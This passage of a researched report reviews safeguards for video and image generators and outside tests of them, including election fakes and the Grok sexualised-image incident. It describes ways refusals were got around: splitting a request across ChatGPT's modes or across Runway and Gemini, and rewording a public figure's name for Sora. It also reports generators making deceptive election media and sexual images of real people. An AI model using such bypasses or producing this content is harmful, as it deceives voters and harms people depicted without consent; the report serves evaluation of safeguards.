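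The program also steers the denoising of each frame away from the concept. Steering each frame separately might change a person's clothes from one frame to the next, so the method includes terms that keep neighbouring frames consistent. Xu and colleagues report 46% less unwanted content on average than with earlier methods, across objects, artistic styles, celebrities and explicit content. This figure doesn't measure how much unwanted content remained.

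*T2VUnlearning* (2025) changes the model's weights instead. It trains two open-weight generators, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, to move their predictions away from what they would normally produce for an unwanted concept.

More recent work has found several reasons why erasure is harder in video:

- *CleanVideo* (2026) lists flicker and inconsistent motion as new ways for erasure to damage the result.
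- *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) found that success depends on which layers of the network a method changes, and that the best layers differ between concepts.
- Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, report that older methods often fail on newer model designs. This applies to image generators such as Flux as well, so it isn't purely a video problem.

*PROBE* (2026) tested three erasure strategies on three video generators and found that every strategy left some ability to produce the erased concept. Sometimes the concept returned gradually during a clip. An average over all frames could hide this, so tests of erasure should report results for the later part of a clip separately.

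Tests are becoming broader. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) tests a steering method on six text-to-video and three image-to-video models, using the same prompts and random seeds before and after steering. All nine are open models, so the results may not apply to the generators that companies sell.

### Which safeguards transfer?

**Policy wording** mostly transfers from images to video. A ban on gore or child abuse means the same thing in both. Temporal risk is the only one of the 12 categories in *T2VSafetyBench* that couldn't apply to a still image. Developers still need to add rules for what people appear to say and do, such as a ban on putting invented words in a real person's mouth. They also have to tell human and automated reviewers to consider the whole clip, since a policy on violence is of little use if the reviewer sees only one frame.

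**Prompt filters** transfer well to video when the harm is explicit in the prompt. In tests by Cao, Ding and colleagues, a language model used as a filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts and none of 225 harmless ones. The eight unsafe prompts it missed didn't produce harmful videos. The filter did far worse on 509 prompts that didn't mention any harm. Of these, 130 were plainly innocent requests on risky subjects. The filter blocked 27 of them, and 31 of the 130 videos were harmful. This is the "civil conflict" problem from Google's reports, and a stricter prompt filter would mainly block more innocent requests.

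**Output checks** designed for images partly work for video. Frame-by-frame classifiers are a sensible way to catch nudity, gore and other harms visible in a still if they sample often enough. They can't catch harm that exists only in the order of the frames. Models that analyze video can, though not yet reliably, and the best system would probably use both. There is no comparable public evidence on detecting harm that depends on the combination of sound and pictures, which is a serious gap now that generators such as Veo 3 produce both.

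**Changes to the model** have the weakest evidence among the safeguards that try to prevent harmful videos. Image methods need substantial changes to work on video, and the erasure tests cover only open-weight models. When Dai and colleagues trained a video generator on human preferences, its videos became more helpful but not clearly less harmful. They also note that a video generator has no obvious way to refuse, unlike a chatbot, which can explain why it won't help. OpenAI's figures for Sora 2 measure only the filters, not changes to the model. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that safeguards for video generators are far less developed than those for language models.

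**Provenance signals** such as C2PA records, visible watermarks and SynthID exist for video, but how well they survive editing is largely unknown. A hidden mark spread over hundreds of frames could give a detector more chances to find it, though video also gives people more ways to lose the mark, such as cutting out a three-second clip, keeping only the sound, or placing one generated shot in a real news report. Google lists SynthID among Veo 3's safeguards without stating whether it marks the sound as well as the picture, and neither Google nor OpenAI reports how often its signals survive such edits. As with edited photos, a label on an otherwise genuine interview wouldn't tell viewers that only one sentence is fake.

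## What do outside tests and real incidents show?

Outside testers use the same version of a generator that customers get, and they choose their own requests. They tend to report far more failures than developers do, partly because the safeguards have real weaknesses and partly because testers and developers count different things.

### Election fakes in spring and October 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in 2026 on false claims about US elections. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, explained the method in Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

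The team first asked popular chatbots how to make fake evidence as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. It then asked them for 100 prompts that would work in any image generator. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote them. When the team tried the prompts, every generator made "at least a decent number" of deceptive images or other media. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden was surprised that the tools often added convincing details nobody had requested, such as government seals.

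The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two companies had made convincing fakes easier to create and the others had changed little.

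| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Drew cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Added a visible watermark | Made more realistic images, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

Ahmed and Doyle's title overstates these results. Gemini's fakes became harder to recognise, which is a different problem from Gemini refusing fewer requests for them. Meta AI did accept a request it had refused in April, but generators can respond differently to the same prompt, so one reversal is weak evidence of a policy change.

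OpenAI's improvement was deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now responds with cartoon-style illustrations to requests for pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. Filtering then depends less on predicting how someone will use the picture. The rule also leaves room for satire, but it inconveniences people with a good reason to want realism.

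### Getting around a refusal in two steps

In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered to make one marked as fictional. The team accepted, then asked the faster version to remove the marking, and it did. By October, OpenAI had fixed this. The faster version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused.

The same trick can work across companies. When the team asked Runway's generator to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The team then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to change the mail back to ballots, which it did. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright may sometimes be better than substituting something harmless.

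The developers' published scores would not reveal either problem. OpenAI scored the instant and thinking modes of Images 2.0 separately and got almost identical results, but an attacker can use whichever product is weakest at each step.

### Why OpenAI's political score looks so much better

OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 reports that one version of the generator produced unsafe images for 0.35% of political prompts and the other for 0.71%. In late October, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. NewsGuard probably tested Images 2.5, since its successor came out on 4 November.

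The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the tests must differ in their prompts or in what counted as a failure, and probably in both. The Brennan Center's fakes included a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. OpenAI's automated grader might pass a similar picture, because it may not break any rule until someone posts it with a false caption. OpenAI doesn't publish its political prompts, and they may include many blunt requests that filters easily recognise.

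OpenAI's cartoon rule is also narrow. It fits the Brennan Center's prompts well because they were about election fraud. But a fake photo that embarrasses a candidate doesn't necessarily depict election interference or discourage voting, so ChatGPT could do better on the Brennan Center's test and still do badly on NewsGuard's. OpenAI announced the rule six weeks after it published the Images 2.5 card, so the card's political score probably doesn't reflect the rule.

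OpenAI's score is relevant to whether ChatGPT follows OpenAI's rules, but NewsGuard's result is more useful to a newsroom worried about fake photos of candidates.

### Sora 2 and invented news

NewsGuard had reported the same percentage for video a year earlier. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, tested Sora 2 on 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They typed each claim as a plain statement, and if Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims (80%), 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing the end of a Super Bowl sponsorship that didn't exist.

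The 80% is a success rate per claim, with up to three attempts at each. If the analysts used all three attempts whenever Sora kept refusing, they made 33 to 38 attempts in total, and 42% to 48% of those succeeded. Developers usually measure something closer to this rate per attempt, but the rate per claim is more relevant to a propagandist, who can easily try three times.

OpenAI reports in its Sora 2 system card that the model's filters blocked 95.5% of videos containing political persuasion that broke its policy. This is compatible with NewsGuard's result because the categories barely overlap. For example, invented news about a soft drink isn't political persuasion. When NewsGuard asked about the videos, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's ban on misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, which the card's scores don't cover.

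Whether a generator looks strict or lax can depend on which requests a test uses. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators for images of 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Sora was highly restrictive, ChatGPT's 4o generator allowed about half of the people, and Grok was the most permissive. Rubinson and Chomnalez had left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI said Sora would refuse to depict public figures. Sora looked lax in their test, which was about invented events, but both findings are probably right.

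Some evidence suggests that Sora videos deceived people outside the tests. NewsGuard found three that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters in October 2025. They got millions of views, and many users seemed to believe them even though the videos still had Sora's watermark.

Chatbots are not much help in checking whether a video is real. In a later NewsGuard test described by The Decoder, Grok failed to recognise 95% of Sora videos as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. The Brennan Center found similar problems with still images, and most chatbots failed to recognise even pictures they had generated.

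### How Grok filled X with sexualised images

Users did not need clever prompts in the Grok scandal. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, xAI's social network X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos. They could ask Grok's public account, under someone else's post, to put the person in a bikini, and the account would publish the result.

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

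Three groups examined large numbers of these images. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, both estimated the total number of sexualised images. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), an earlier analysis published by the nonprofit AI Forensics, describes a collection of images without estimating a total.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
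|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | – | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An OpenAI model scored each image for sexual content, photorealism and whether it showed a minor, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*. People then checked the images the model had flagged as likely to show a child.

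The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The model classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, so the estimates are

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images,

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children.

The first figure has a small random error, about 30,000 images either way, because the sample was large. The second is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

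Mistakes by the classifier could matter more. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

That is good for a category that covers 65% of the sample, but it is weak evidence of how well the model recognised children, who appeared as sexualised subjects in only 0.5% of the images. The manual check removed false alarms but couldn't find children the model had missed. If the model recognised only 80% of the children, the true figure would be about 29,000.

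The Times used one model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It described its estimate as conservative. Its smaller image total explains little of the difference from CCDH, because applying CCDH's 65% rate to 4.4 million images still gives about 2.9 million. The rest of the difference must come mostly from leaving out men and from judging differently what is sexual.

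Other estimates varied even more. A researcher cited by TechSpot calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Indicator reports that the AI detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, while CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and counted only images it considered non-consensual in the stream it could observe.

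CCDH and the Times didn't measure consent, so their estimates don't establish how many of the images were made without it. Most of them probably were, given what users were asking for. heise's *Analyses* calls all the images in both estimates deepfakes, but a photorealistic image can also show an invented person, or a user who asked to appear in a bikini, as Musk apparently did.

### What X restricted and what it left open

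On 8 January (Conger and colleagues) or 9 January (The Independent), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions and said that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

The account then ignored most requests for bikinis, but it still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the app could reportedly still undress real people. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, found that people had used it to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

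On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. If the same share of all the images in CCDH's estimate was still accessible, that would be nearly 7,000 images.

X and xAI didn't respond to the Times's request for comment. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account. A chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post may not have been a considered statement by xAI.

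X stopped most of the bikini requests about two weeks after launching the feature, which suggests it could have done so earlier. OpenAI's Sora already had a filter in 2024 that processed the prompt and the uploaded picture together. The main failure seems to have been releasing the feature without an adequate check, since many of the requests were explicit enough for a simple one to catch.

### What xAI and Midjourney publish

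Before the incident, xAI's acceptable use policy already banned depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Users could argue that a bikini image isn't pornographic, but Grok also made much more explicit images despite the policy. xAI had also given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025. Its 2025 model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 mainly report tests of written answers, which reveal little about photo editing.

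xAI also publishes some of Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. Norden thinks they explain why Grok helped with the election test. The list of forbidden activities included building a nuclear bomb but not election disinformation, and Grok's reply pointed this out. In a later run, the reply no longer mentioned the omission, but Grok still wrote the prompts.

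A published system prompt is useful because it shows what the company told the model to refuse, often more specifically than a general policy does. It doesn't show how often the model follows those instructions or what the filters around it do. X's January announcement likewise gave a clear rule, but journalists had to find out for themselves how well it worked and where it didn't apply.

By 2024, Midjourney's rules for users included a policy on election disinformation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found that Midjourney still produced misleading election images in 65% of test runs, the highest rate of any tool it tested. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator had similar policies and also made misleading pictures of voters and ballots. A written policy is poor evidence that a generator will block such images unless its failure rate has been measured.

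### How far can outside tests be trusted?

Many outside tests are small. If NewsGuard's 20 claims were a random sample of false news, the 95% confidence interval for Sora 2's 80% failure rate would be about 58% to 92%. A test of that size can still reveal large differences. In an earlier NewsGuard test with 20 prompts, Grok produced false or misleading images for 16, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E for 2. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 16 and 2. But to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 80% and 70%, a tester would need about 300 prompts for each product.

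Products also change quickly. On 10 October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez got around Sora's block on the Ukrainian president by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but the same request failed five days later. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, or the first result may have been luck.

The testers have their own interests. CCDH campaigns against the kind of content it was counting, and Musk had sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and Musk's company appealed. NewsGuard sells services to AI companies, so it benefits if people worry about false claims. These are reasons to read the definitions carefully, but they don't make the findings false. Even without CCDH's findings, the Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

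A more general weakness is that these tests rarely measure over-refusal. The Brennan Center's results, for example, don't show how many harmless election pictures ChatGPT now also turns into cartoons, though they make OpenAI's switch to cartoons look like a clear success.

A successful test also doesn't show how much harm people do with a product. EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard found 32 false claims about the midterms in 432 places online by 26 October, but the count doesn't establish how many involved AI. The Grok estimates are stronger evidence of how much harm people do because they count images that people actually requested and Grok posted publicly.

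Those estimates cover only what outsiders could see, and researchers can't inspect images that users make privately in the app. Musk claimed in January that people had used Grok's text-to-image feature to make 5.5 billion images in 30 days. At that rate, the 4.6 million images CCDH sampled from would equal about 0.2% of the feature's output over 11 days. Public data can also be hard to get. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.
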